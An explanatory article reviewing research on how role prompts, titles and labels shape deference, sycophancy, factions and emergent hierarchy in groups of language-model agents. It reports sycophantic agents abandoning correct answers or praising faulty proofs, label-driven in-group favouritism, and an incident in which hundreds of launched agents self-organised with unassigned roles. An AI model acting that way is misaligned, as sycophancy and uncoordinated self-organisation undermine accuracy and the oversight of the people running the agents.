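# How Role Prompts Shape Hierarchy in Groups of AI Agents

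## What is a role prompt, and what counts as an emergent hierarchy?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it is given. An agent is a language model run in a loop. On each turn, software gives the model instructions and a history of events, the model replies with a message or an action, and the software adds the result to the history. Developers often set several agents to work on one task, and they usually begin by giving each agent a role, such as leader, expert, critic or junior. The instructions that set an agent's position in the group are its role prompt.

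Giving AI agents job titles became standard practice in 2023 with three systems that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models*. CAMEL paired two models in complementary roles, while MetaGPT and ChatDev staffed imaginary software companies with agents.

Titles divide work among people, but they also affect how people behave. Subordinates hold back, bosses interrupt, and meetings drift towards the view of whoever ranks highest. Whether titles have the same effect among language models is still an open question, largely because they usually come with other differences between the agents. The agent called "leader" often also speaks first, hands out the tasks and has the last word, and any of these could make the others follow it.

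### Building a group of agents

All the agents in a group can run on the same model. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a manager and its specialist workers share one model but differ in the actions they can take, the instructions they receive and the history they can see. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) uses a simpler setup, making five agents from one DeepSeek model with five system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. A conversation between a senior expert and a junior trainee may therefore be one model responding to itself under two descriptions. Other developers mix models, so the agents differ in ability before anyone assigns them roles.

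The rest of the group is ordinary software. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, list its usual parts: a layer that coordinates the agents, rules for passing messages, a shared memory and a division of roles. A central controller can coordinate the agents, or they can coordinate directly with each other. The developer also decides whether all the agents read one common transcript or each keeps a private history.

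Speaking order matters too. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In one, the agents do not communicate. In the chain, they speak in a fixed order, and each hears everyone who spoke before it. In the centralised version, a leader messages all followers, waits for their replies and then makes its plan. Followers do not plan until they receive the leader's message. Because it speaks first, this leader would set the agenda even if it were not called a leader.

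### The parts of a role prompt

A prompt for a team leader might read: "You are the team leader. You are calm and decisive, with twenty years of experience. Assign the tasks, and hear every member before you choose a plan. Your choice is final."

The opening sentence is the role label, which is just a title. Next comes a persona, which describes character and background. The instruction to assign tasks and hear everyone is a rule of conduct. The last sentence describes a structural power, but only the software can grant it. Whatever its title, the agent has that power if the software carries out whichever plan it picks, but not if the software counts votes. A fifth variable, whether the other agents know about the role, lies outside the leader's prompt. If the title appears only in the leader's own instructions, the leader may well start giving orders, but the other agents can't defer to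 the title because they haven't seen it.

| Variable | In the example | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "team leader" | Call the agent "Agent A" |
| Persona | calm, decisive, experienced | Remove the description, or give it to everyone |
| Rules of conduct | assign tasks, hear every member | Give all agents the same rules |
| Structural power | the final choice of plan | Let the software count votes |
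| Disclosure | the others learn who leads | Keep the title out of their prompts |

Real prompts are seldom this tidy. The leader prompt that Yang and colleagues print has a label and three duties but no persona. The matching follower prompt includes the duty to "Wait for and follow the leader's directives", and the software makes the followers wait anyway. The title, the rule and the order of messages could each explain why followers go along with the leader. The result therefore isn't evidence about the effect of titles, though this is not a flaw in a study of cooperation.

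An agent's title also may not match its power. The manager in *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization* has less freedom than many "junior" agents in other systems, because it must delegate to at least one specialist, can call its analyst only once, and must submit its proposed answer to an independent verifier before the answer counts.

Some researchers vary one part of the role prompt at a time. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) pair an agent called "General Public" with a second agent and change only the second agent's name, to Judge, Mentor, Expert or one of six other titles. A model can still infer a good deal from the name alone, because "expert" implies knowledge and "judge" implies a right to rule. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) vary the persona instead, placing debating agents on an eight-step scale from troublemaker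 to peacemaker without ranking one debater above another.

Most studies change several parts of the role prompt together, as Barkett (2026) did in a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Barkett had pairs of agents rate the tone of film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. In a pilot, the agents differed only in their described credentials and expertise, and how often they yielded differed by 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance (p = .23). Barkett then called one agent the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. The gap rose to 35 points. Barkett concludes that models respond far more to instructions about rank than to social signals of it. That is plausible, but the second version added titles, a ranking and a rule of precedence all at once, so their separate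 effects on the gap are unknown.

A similar problem affects claims that a team with roles performs better than a single model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the gain may come from the collaboration, the protocol, the careful wording of the role prompts, or the extra computation that several agents use. Two papers that both report an effect of leadership can therefore have measured different things.

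### Assigned and emergent hierarchy

An assigned hierarchy is a ranking that someone wrote into the prompts or the software. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls the usual practice static role allocation, meaning that the developer decides who does what before the task begins. Another survey, *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), lists the usual roles as a leader who coordinates and settles conflicts, executors who carry out the work, critics who check it, and facilitators who manage communication. Roles without formal rank can also matter. A mediator is supposed to be neutral, and the worry is capture, which means systematically favouring one party for reasons other than the merits.

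An emergent hierarchy is a lasting inequality of influence that develops as agents interact and that nobody specified. If a prompt includes the rule "follow the leader", an agent that obeys it shows that it can follow instructions. It would presumably also obey a rule to follow the agent whose name comes last in the alphabet. But if the prompt gives one agent the title "leader" without any such rule, and another agent defers to it when it would not have deferred to "Agent A" on the same evidence, the deference comes from the model rather than from the developer's instructions.

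Even so, this is only partly emergent, since the developer assigned the title. The purest case is a group in which no agent receives a role and any ranking must arise from the agents' exchange. Many experiments also cannot meet the "lasting" condition. Barkett used a new pair of agents for every review, so each pair met only once. Barkett's thesis is about status hierarchies, but the experiment measured deference within a single decision. A ranking that settles over time would need repeated meetings.

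Van Duijn and colleagues treat assigned and emergent order as two ends of a spectrum, because tightly scripted systems regularly behave in ways nobody scripted. In AgentVerse, for example, a system with four fixed stages of work, agents began volunteering help to their peers and changing their behaviour when others criticised it.

Conversely, a hierarchy can be written into prompts but have little effect on how the agents behave. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) examines systems in which a senior agent has an explicit duty to weigh, verify or relay what its subordinates send up. The experimenters altered the subordinates' material and checked whether the senior agent's output changed as its duty required. Prompts that spelled out the duty reduced failures but did not eliminate them. Role prompts therefore show the hierarchy the designer intended, but finding out which agents have influence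 requires observing their behaviour.

### Influence, deference and sycophancy

Influence is the broadest of these terms. An agent has influence if the group's answer or another agent's position would have been different without that agent. Both a good argument and the right to speak last give an agent influence.

Deference is narrower. It means moving towards another agent's position because of who that agent is, regardless of its evidence. The tendency behind it is authority bias, which *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) defines as giving a higher-status speaker's statement more weight even when a lower-status speaker offers the same argument. Researchers can test for this bias by attributing the same argument to a higher-status and a lower-status speaker and checking whether it persuades more often when it comes from the higher-status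 one.

Sycophancy began as a term for how models treat their users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who meant a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, think this too narrow, since a model can mislead by praise or omission without stating anything false. They require three things:

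- The user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a claim to expertise.
- The reply shifts towards that cue.
- The shift costs something in accuracy, scrutiny or independence.

A model that changes its answer because it received better evidence fails the last condition, so it is not sycophantic. A model that is merely polite is not sycophantic either.

Yao and colleagues apply the idea to agents, calling an agent sycophantic when it agrees too readily with another agent and puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to join the others in a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge echoes whichever side sounds more polished. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which studies single models, counts only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

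Deference and sycophancy overlap, but either can occur without the other. A trainee agent that doubts its own reading of an X-ray and adopts the specialist's is deferring without being sycophantic, and it may be right to defer. Two agents can also be sycophantic when there is no hierarchy between them, as when agents of equal rank praise each other's faulty proofs.

### Measuring who yields to whom

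Barkett's thesis supplies a simple measure. An agent's deference rate is the share of trials in which it moves its answer towards its partner's first answer. The deference asymmetry is the difference between the two rates:

asymmetry = rate of the low-ranked agent − rate of the high-ranked agent

Suppose two copies of one model, a "junior" and a "senior", disagree on 100 questions. The junior moves towards the senior's answer on 50 of them, and the senior moves towards the junior's on 20, an asymmetry of 30 percentage points. Without the titles, each agent yields on 35. The titles have then made the junior yield 15 points more often and the senior 15 points less often, so half of the asymmetry comes from the senior yielding less often. The 30-point figure alone doesn't show this, and it would be the same if the junior yielded on 90 questions and the senior on 60. Separating the two effects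 requires both agents' rates, with and without titles.

Barkett found a similar pattern. When two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had equal status, they yielded in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials. When they were assigned ranks, the senior's rate fell to 24.1% and the junior's rose to 59.2%. The senior's rate changed slightly more than the junior's.

The measure means little unless the agents are equally competent and have the same evidence. If the senior runs on a model that is right 80% of the time and the junior on one that is right 60% of the time, it is reasonable for the junior to yield more often, and the asymmetry could appear without any titles. If only the leader has read the contract, agreement with the leader about it is not evidence that rank had an effect. Giving two copies of one model the same text removes both problems.

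Comparisons across different pairs of models need more care than they usually get. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and gave them equal status, the weaker model yielded in 77.9% of trials, compared with 44.1% for matched copies. Barkett attributes this to capability, but the stronger model yielded in 75.7% of trials, and a difference of about two percentage points is hardly a hierarchy. Each agent also saw only a number from the other, so it is hard to see how either could have recognised the better judge. A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model often give the same rating to begin with, so neither has any reason to yield, while two different models disagree more.

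### Why a title might matter at all

In novels, emails and meeting minutes, juniors tend to hedge and seniors tend to speak with certainty. A model trained to continue such text may reproduce this pattern when the word "junior" appears in its prompt. Its training data may also include research on the pattern. Barkett, who adapted a 1972 experiment by Berger and colleagues, concedes that the models' training data almost certainly included that study or others like it. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same difficulty about simulated societies, where it is often unclear whether a norm arose among the agents or came from the training text.

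A different explanation is the training that comes after a model has learned from text. For most models, developers then reward the replies that people prefer, which favours models that follow instructions and avoid conflict. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the agreement in debates between agents to this stage, on the grounds that it penalises confrontation and dissent. On this account, a title works as a weak instruction, and "you are the junior" amounts to a request to behave like one.

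Yielding may also be reasonable. If an agent learns that its partner is an expert, it has evidence about how likely the partner is to be right, and it makes sense to move part of the way towards the partner's answer. Expectation states theory, a related account of human groups from sociology, holds that people form expectations of each other's competence from visible signs of status and give more influence to those they expect to be more competent, even when the signs are irrelevant to the task. Berger and colleagues told Air Force enlisted men that their partner was either an officer or another enlisted man, then had them judge whether a pattern of rectangles contained more black or more white. The theory predicted that the men would give way more often to a supposed officer.

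The three explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results. If agents are replaying patterns from text, an irrelevant title such as "colonel" should still have an effect on a question about film reviews. If they are obeying a faint instruction, the effect should grow as the wording becomes more commanding, as it did between Barkett's pilot and main experiment. If they are drawing a reasonable inference, the effect should shrink once they learn that the titles were assigned at random, or once they can see each other's record. Barkett's main experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because its senior agent was an expert in the task, so a junior agent might have yielded for any of the three reasons.

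## Do hierarchies form when no roles are assigned?

To measure the effect of a title, an experimenter has to know how the group behaves without one. If agents without titles still sort themselves into leaders and followers, the title explains only part of a titled leader's influence.

Agents can organise themselves without being told to. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) cites an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents had organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and task assignments that nobody had designed.

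Agents can take on different roles and divide tasks without any agent ranking above another. Few experiments on groups with no assigned roles track lasting influence. Most measure something easier, such as how differently the agents behave or how well they divide the work.

### Agents that behave differently

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) put seven different models in a group chat and gave them a project to plan, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline. The two-line system prompt told each agent its name, such as "Agent-A", and listed the rest of the group. El Kandoussi ran 12 versions of the experiment, changing the mix of models, the names or the prompt, for a total of 208 runs and 13,786 messages.

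Two more models then labelled each message for five behaviours: short remarks without content, comments on the conversation itself, handing a task to another agent, naming at least two specific technologies, and agreeing with another agent by name. An agent's profile records how often it showed each behaviour. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which here is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common.

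| Version | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Seven different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| Same, without the agent's own name | 0.68 |
| Same, with real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model, neutral names | 0.85 |
| Seven different models, empty system prompt | 0.89 |

Copies of one model mostly behaved alike, so differences between the models seem to cause much of the variation. The prompt mattered too, since removing two lines from it made the seven models as similar to one another as copies of a single model, although removing either line alone made no statistically significant difference. When real model names replaced labels such as "Agent-A", all the agents shifted towards technical discussion, and they assigned tasks and expressed agreement less often.

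These differences in behaviour may not amount to rank. The models differed in how often they assigned tasks, which is the closest of the five behaviours to leadership. But El Kandoussi counted only the assignments, not whether anyone carried them out, so a model that assigned many tasks may have had no influence. When real names were used, no single model became dominant.

The chat deliberately included an eighth agent that returned an error on every turn because the provider had withdrawn its model. A group with a leader would presumably have reassigned that agent's work, but agents explicitly did so only three times in 21 baseline conversations. More often they just noted that the agent was missing.

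El Kandoussi also ran each model alone. Only 4.2% of messages then showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi takes this as confirmation that the profiles come from interaction. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because handing over a task and agreeing by name both require another agent. Agents named specific technologies in 39% of messages in groups but only 4% alone. This is better evidence, because an agent can name technologies without other agents present.

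Copies of one model can also settle into different roles. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

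Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the guessing game. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and asked agents to think about what the others might guess. Lasting differences between agents, with some consistently guessing higher than others, appeared in more groups with personas than without, and in still more with the extra instruction. Success rates did not differ significantly.

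This is a division of labour among equals, because no agent saw another's guess and so none could defer to another. The strongest roles were also prompted, since the last prompt told agents to "Consider what roles other agents might be playing" and to complement them. Personas made agents more distinct, even though details such as a background in quantum computing had no bearing on the game and conferred no rank. An experiment that gives one agent a title and a character, and its partner neither, therefore changes more than rank.

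### Agents that choose their own jobs

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested whether groups work better when agents pick their own roles. The experiment covered more than 25,000 task runs with eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight coordination protocols, four of which Dochkina reports in detail. The tasks were invented business problems, ranging from a security review to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief. Another model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use, giving a quality score between 0.25 and 1.

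The sequential protocol did best. It works as follows:

1. The software puts the agents in a fixed order.
2. The first agent reads the task, chooses a role for itself and does its part.
3. Each later agent reads the task and all the finished work so far. It then chooses a role and contributes, or sits the task out.
4. The run ends when every agent has had its turn.

The table compares it with the other three protocols in a pilot with eight agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini.

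| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents know about the others | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent | Finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | Roles the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | Roles taken in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In a larger comparison, 16 agents worked on projects with several dependent phases. Quality was 12 to 14% higher with the sequential protocol than with the coordinator on each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the coordinator scored 0.767.

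Dochkina concludes that developers should stop assigning roles in advance, but we can't judge whether the results support this without looking at what each agent could see.

The two protocols in which agents chose roles without seeing any finished work did worse than the coordinator protocol, so free choice of roles cannot fully explain the results. The coordinator's workers were also at a disadvantage because they all worked at the same time and could not build on each other's results. A fairer test would have a coordinator assign the roles and the agents then work in turn, which none of the four protocols does.

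The sequential group also has unequal positions, even though no prompt mentions rank. The software decides who goes first, and the first agent frames the problem for everyone after it, much like the leader that speaks first in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The last agent sees all the earlier responses, and no agent responds to it.

Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names across the experiment, and agents generally chose again for each task. The number probably exaggerates the variety, since two names for the same job count as two roles. In groups of 256, about 45% of agents chose to do nothing, and quality was no better than with 64 agents. But these were simple tasks on which quality was already about 0.96, so extra agents had little room to improve it.

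Dochkina also reports that shallow hierarchies formed spontaneously. Their depth grew from 1 level with 4 agents to 2 with 64, and averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest. But depth here means the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, so it doesn't necessarily reflect rank. An editor who waits for a writer's draft, for example, depends on the writer without being the writer's subordinate. The agents also kept changing roles, so a ranking had little opportunity to last.

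Weaker models seemed to need more direction. In a looser arrangement with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when agents chose their own roles than when the roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), while the open-weight model GLM-5 did worse when agents chose (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that fixed roles help models below some threshold of ability. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and GLM-5 still gained 12% from the sequential protocol, where its agents also chose their own roles. Perhaps GLM-5 agents could choose sensible roles when they saw what the others had finished, and struggled only when they had to guess.

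### Influence that becomes unequal

Of these experiments, a simulated village comes closest to measuring an emergent hierarchy. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* to reproduce the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's picture of rural China, in which obligation and cooperation weaken with social distance. The village has 18 agents. Twelve are split evenly between two clans, and the other six belong to neither. In each of 30 rounds, the agents discuss who should produce what. An agent can propose a division of labour for itself and up to three others, but each agent makes its own final choice. No agent has a title or the power to enforce a plan.

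Ji and colleagues measure an agent's authority by how closely the others' choices match its proposals. Authority remained unequal throughout the simulation. It went mainly to agents who made many proposals, while wealth and the complexity of an agent's speeches had no reliable effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from setting the agenda.

That is plausible, but the measure makes this result more likely. An agent that makes no proposals to others has zero authority by definition. A match between proposal and choice also doesn't prove influence. If one villager suggests that another do the work it already does best, the second villager may have planned to do so anyway.

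The design also builds in more social structure than the word "emergent" suggests. No prompt names a chief, but the clans exist from the start, and agents know which one they belong to. After each round, agents are prompted to rate the others' actions on five scales, including how much respect or status an action conferred and whether it was an attempt to command, negotiate or submit. Each agent then judges the others morally and updates a score from 1 to 5 for how close it feels to each of them.

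Ji and colleagues removed the ratings, the moral judgments and the closeness scores to test how much they matter. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They also report 70% for GPT-4o-mini, but almost all of that model's figures in the comparison are identical to DeepSeek's, which looks like a copying error. The drop suggests that ordinary agents, whose prompts don't ask about status, would follow one another's proposals much less than these agents did. It doesn't show how much of the inequality would remain, because the average would also fall if all agents lost influence equally.

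### Labels that carry no rank

Labels can also reshape a group without ranking anyone. Del Giudice and colleagues placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in a game called Leader Election. In each round, every agent votes for a leader and sends a message to two others. The group succeeds if any candidate receives at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In a second game, Exclusion, the agents vote to remove members one at a time until few enough remain.

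Del Giudice and colleagues varied only what the agents knew about each other. Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and some saw names shuffled so that every agent had a false one. In another version, colours such as teal and coral replaced the names. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

To detect factions, the experimenters recorded how often an agent's next vote matched that of a peer who had just written to it. An algorithm then grouped agents who tended to agree, and the experimenters compared these groups with the labels. A score near 0 means the groups and labels are unrelated, and 1 means they match exactly. Without labels, scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.08. With true family names, they were 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion. When the names were false, the factions mostly followed the false names, and colour labels also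 produced factions.

The agents could not have relied much on knowing which model family they belonged to. The models named the right family in 35% of answers when the prompt contained no label, and they repeated a false label in 78% of answers when given one.

The factions made it harder to agree on a leader, especially in larger groups:

| Agents | Elections that succeeded, no labels | Elections that succeeded, true labels | Average rounds, no labels | Average rounds, true labels |
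|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |

The same happened in another version, where the task had a correct answer. The group faced a graduate-level science question, and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. With nine agents, true labels lowered the success rate from 82% to 75%.

Unlabelled groups almost always chose a leader because the prompt asked them to. In the basic game, the run ended with the vote, so nobody had to follow the winner. This doesn't show whether elected leaders help a group. Labels split the groups into camps of equal standing, which made it harder to create a hierarchy.

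This result is compatible with El Kandoussi's finding that real model names made agents more alike. El Kandoussi compared how agents talk, while Del Giudice and colleagues looked at whom they agree with, and agents that talk alike can still vote in blocs.

### Where favouritism comes from

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tests whether a label creates loyalty directly or only helps agents recognise and copy a pattern. In each simulation, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then makes a series of separate decisions, with or without the labels and with or without a record of the earlier rounds. Chen ran about 4,400 simulations on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

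The size of the label's effect depended on whether models could keep points for themselves. When GPT-4.1-mini had to give all ten points away, the label alone made it give its own group 6.2 points more than the other. When it could keep points, the label's effect fell to 1.8. Seeing the earlier rounds added 0.4 points when it had to give everything away and 3.8 when it could keep points. When keeping points was allowed, seeing the earlier rounds had a larger effect than the label on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

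Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. Favouritism almost disappeared after agents read that everyone had shared equally. When they read that their own group had favoured the other, agents on all eighteen models also favoured the other group. Even GPT-6 Astra, which split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the live games, gave its own group 5.6 points more after reading a history in which each group favoured itself.

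An individual's past behaviour could also matter more than group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Chen concludes that agents show favouritism because they conform to what they have seen their group do, not because they are attached to the group. The scripted histories support this well, because changing only the history reversed the preference. The conclusion fits some models better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose also removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1-mini, though the nine stronger OpenAI models showed the effect under every wording.

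This may explain part of what happened in the elections. Agents lose nothing by voting, as in the version of Chen's game where bare labels had the largest effect. They also see some of each other's votes round after round, so if some agents favour their own label early on, others could copy them. If so, the factions should shrink when voting involves a personal loss, but neither experiment tests this.

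Chen also tested a setup with a wealth hierarchy from the start. Three groups of four agents began with about 105, 55 and 5 points each, and every agent could see everyone's wealth. Over ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest on 11 of 15 models, so the gap between them usually narrowed. Poor agents rarely accepted a free offer to change groups, usually explaining that members of their own group had treated them well.

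### What a designer gets without assigning ranks

A designer who assigns no ranks can expect a loose division of labour, along with any inequality that comes from the speaking order and the mix of models. None of these six experiments shows agents without titles building a lasting chain of command on their own. The experiments don't rule this out, though, because only Ji and colleagues tracked influence over many rounds, and their prompts repeatedly mentioned status.

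Even without assigned ranks, agents may form unintended camps if they can see which company's model each of them runs on. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend keeping that information out of the agents' prompts and in the coordinating software, which may need it to route tasks. This also helps anyone testing the effect of a role title, since camps formed around model names could obscure that effect.

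## Do agents defer to a title when nothing else differs?

A direct test of whether agents defer to a title would give two copies of one model the same evidence and change only what the prompt calls them. Two experiments from 2026 come close to such a test, and in both the agents with higher titles gained influence. The control groups suggest that the title mainly affected the agent that held it, by making it less willing to change its mind. Some of the other agent's apparent deference may come from how the experimenters set up their comparisons.

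### Pairs with different ranks

Expectation states theory, which links influence to expected competence, also tries to explain why rankings last. Sociologists kept finding that people who start as equals soon differ in how much they talk and how much the others heed them. When a group expects someone to do well, it gives that person more chances to speak and judges their suggestions more favourably. The person's greater influence then seems to justify the expectation.

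Berger and colleagues' experiment with airmen isolated one step of this process, the moment when someone decides whether to give way to a partner of another rank. Barkett rebuilt it for pairs of agents:

1. Each agent receives a system prompt that describes its status. It then reads a film review and rates its tone from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each agent reads a profile of its partner, covering education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise.
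3. Each agent sees both ratings.
4. Each agent keeps or revises its own rating. The prompt encourages it to consider its partner's judgment and adds that only the accuracy of the final rating matters.

Barkett ran six versions of the experiment, each with about 500 reviews. Two versions used identical copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and the other four paired it with GPT-3.5-turbo. A move towards the partner's rating counts as deference only if it exceeds 0.01.

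| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Titles | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| A copy of itself | Senior, with a junior partner | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, with a junior partner | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, with a senior partner | 77.1% | 74.1% |

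Between identical copies, the titles appear to have moved both sides, but the junior's half of the change is doubtful.

The problem is that Barkett's rate covers every review, including those on which the two agents agreed from the start. Berger and colleagues measured how often people kept their first choice when their partner disagreed. Initial agreement was probably common in the equal pair, where both copies had the same description in their prompts. In the ranked pair, one copy rated the review as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee, which probably led to more disagreements. The junior could then have deferred on more reviews without being any more willing to defer.

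Barkett doesn't report how often the agents disagreed, but the confidence intervals give some indication. In the equal pair, the two agents' deference rates differed by 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If the agents had deferred independently, the interval would have been more than four times as wide. They must have deferred on nearly the same reviews, which would happen if both changed position almost every time they disagreed. In that case, agents of equal rank were already deferring about as often as the measure allows, and a junior title could hardly make them defer more.

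The mixed pairs fit this reading. A junior title barely changed GPT-4.1-nano's deference rate compared with no title, while a senior title halved it, from 75.7% to 37.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78% of trials regardless of the titles.

Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status, and that a high title mainly makes the stronger model defer less. The figures support the second claim better than the first. GPT-3.5-turbo's senior title may have had no effect because the model detected that the other was a better judge, as Barkett suggests, or because such descriptions generally have little effect on it. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with different ranks would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Barkett did not test this.

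The senior's prompt also described it as an expert "whose assessments carry the most weight", which comes close to an instruction not to defer. Both models were also small and old. GPT-4.1-nano dates from April 2025 and this version of GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023. A stronger model might follow a ranking more faithfully, or it might discount one that is irrelevant to the review.

### Nine titles in one conversation

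Choi and colleagues came closer to a bare title. They took their nine titles from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who in 1959 divided power by its source. Three of the five types can come from a role:

- Legitimate power exists when people accept that someone has a right to direct them. The titles were Judge, Foreman and Management.
- Referent power exists when people respect someone and want to be like them. The titles were Supervisor, Leader and Mentor.
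- Expert power exists when people think someone knows more than they do. The titles were Specialist, Expert and Attorney.

French and Raven's other two types, reward and coercive power, rest on the ability to reward or punish, which a title alone does not provide. The sorting is debatable, since most supervisors owe their influence to their position and could just as well be grouped with the foreman.

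The agents worked in ChatEval, a system in which they discuss two pieces of writing and choose the better one. Choi and colleagues wanted a task without a clear right answer, so that agents would not agree just because one of them was correct. General Public, the agent without a title, spoke first, and the two then alternated for 12 turns. Both prompts called the agent a referee and told it to think critically.

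After turns 1, 4, 8 and 12, the experimenters asked General Public to score both texts out of ten. They kept these scores out of the conversation. They also recorded which text the titled agent preferred after its first contribution, at turn 2, and used that choice as a fixed reference point:

agreement at turn t = share of cases in which General Public's choice at turn t matches the titled agent's choice at turn 2

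If agreement rises after turn 1, the General Public agent has moved towards the titled agent's position. The experiment used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with 80 pairs of texts from the FairEval collection and 60 from Topical-Chat. The table gives the average change from turn 1 to turn 4, calculated from the results for each title because the averages in the paper's text do not match those results.

| Model and texts | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
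|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | +1.6 points | +8.4 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | +10.0 | +18.3 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | +10.4 | +11.7 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | +10.6 | +9.4 | +8.3 |

General Public moved mostly by turn 4, and agreement changed little after that. Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones, as they do among people who evaluate things together. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion on both sets of texts, but DeepSeek R1's don't. With DeepSeek R1, legitimate titles gained as much agreement as expert titles on one set and more on the other. Its agreement also started at 78 to 93%, so no title had much room to gain. There were only 80 pairs of texts, so each pair is worth 1.25 points, and some of the differences between titles come down to a few pairs.

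By turn 4 the titled agent has also made its case twice. The arguments themselves may have persuaded General Public, which might have moved just as far for an untitled partner. This first experiment had no untitled pair to compare with.

### Changing only the label

In the second experiment, Choi and colleagues recorded conversations between two General Public agents, then relabelled the second speaker with titles such as judge and mentor, without changing either speaker's words. They collected the scores again for each title.

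| Model and texts | No title, turn 1 | No title, turn 4 | With titles, turn 1 | With titles, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91.3% | 98.8% | 54–74% | 63–78% |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 71.7% | 75.0% | 47–63% | 52–73% |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 93.8% | 98.8% | 80–88% | 96–100% |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 86.7% | 91.7% | 85–92% | 95–98% |

The ranges run from the lowest title to the highest. The GPT-4o ranges leave out Management, whose results for the two sets of texts seem to have been swapped.

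Agreement rose by 3 to 8 points without any title, so some of the movement in the first experiment probably had nothing to do with authority. With DeepSeek R1, the titled pairs' final agreement was level with the untitled pair's on one set of texts and slightly higher on the other. With GPT-4o, it was lower on both.

The larger difference is at the start. An untitled second agent usually preferred the same text as the agent that had just spoken, and a titled one did so less often, except when DeepSeek R1 judged the Topical-Chat texts. Choi and colleagues infer that titled agents have influence because they hold their position while the others are flexible, so the pair drifts towards the titled agent's view.

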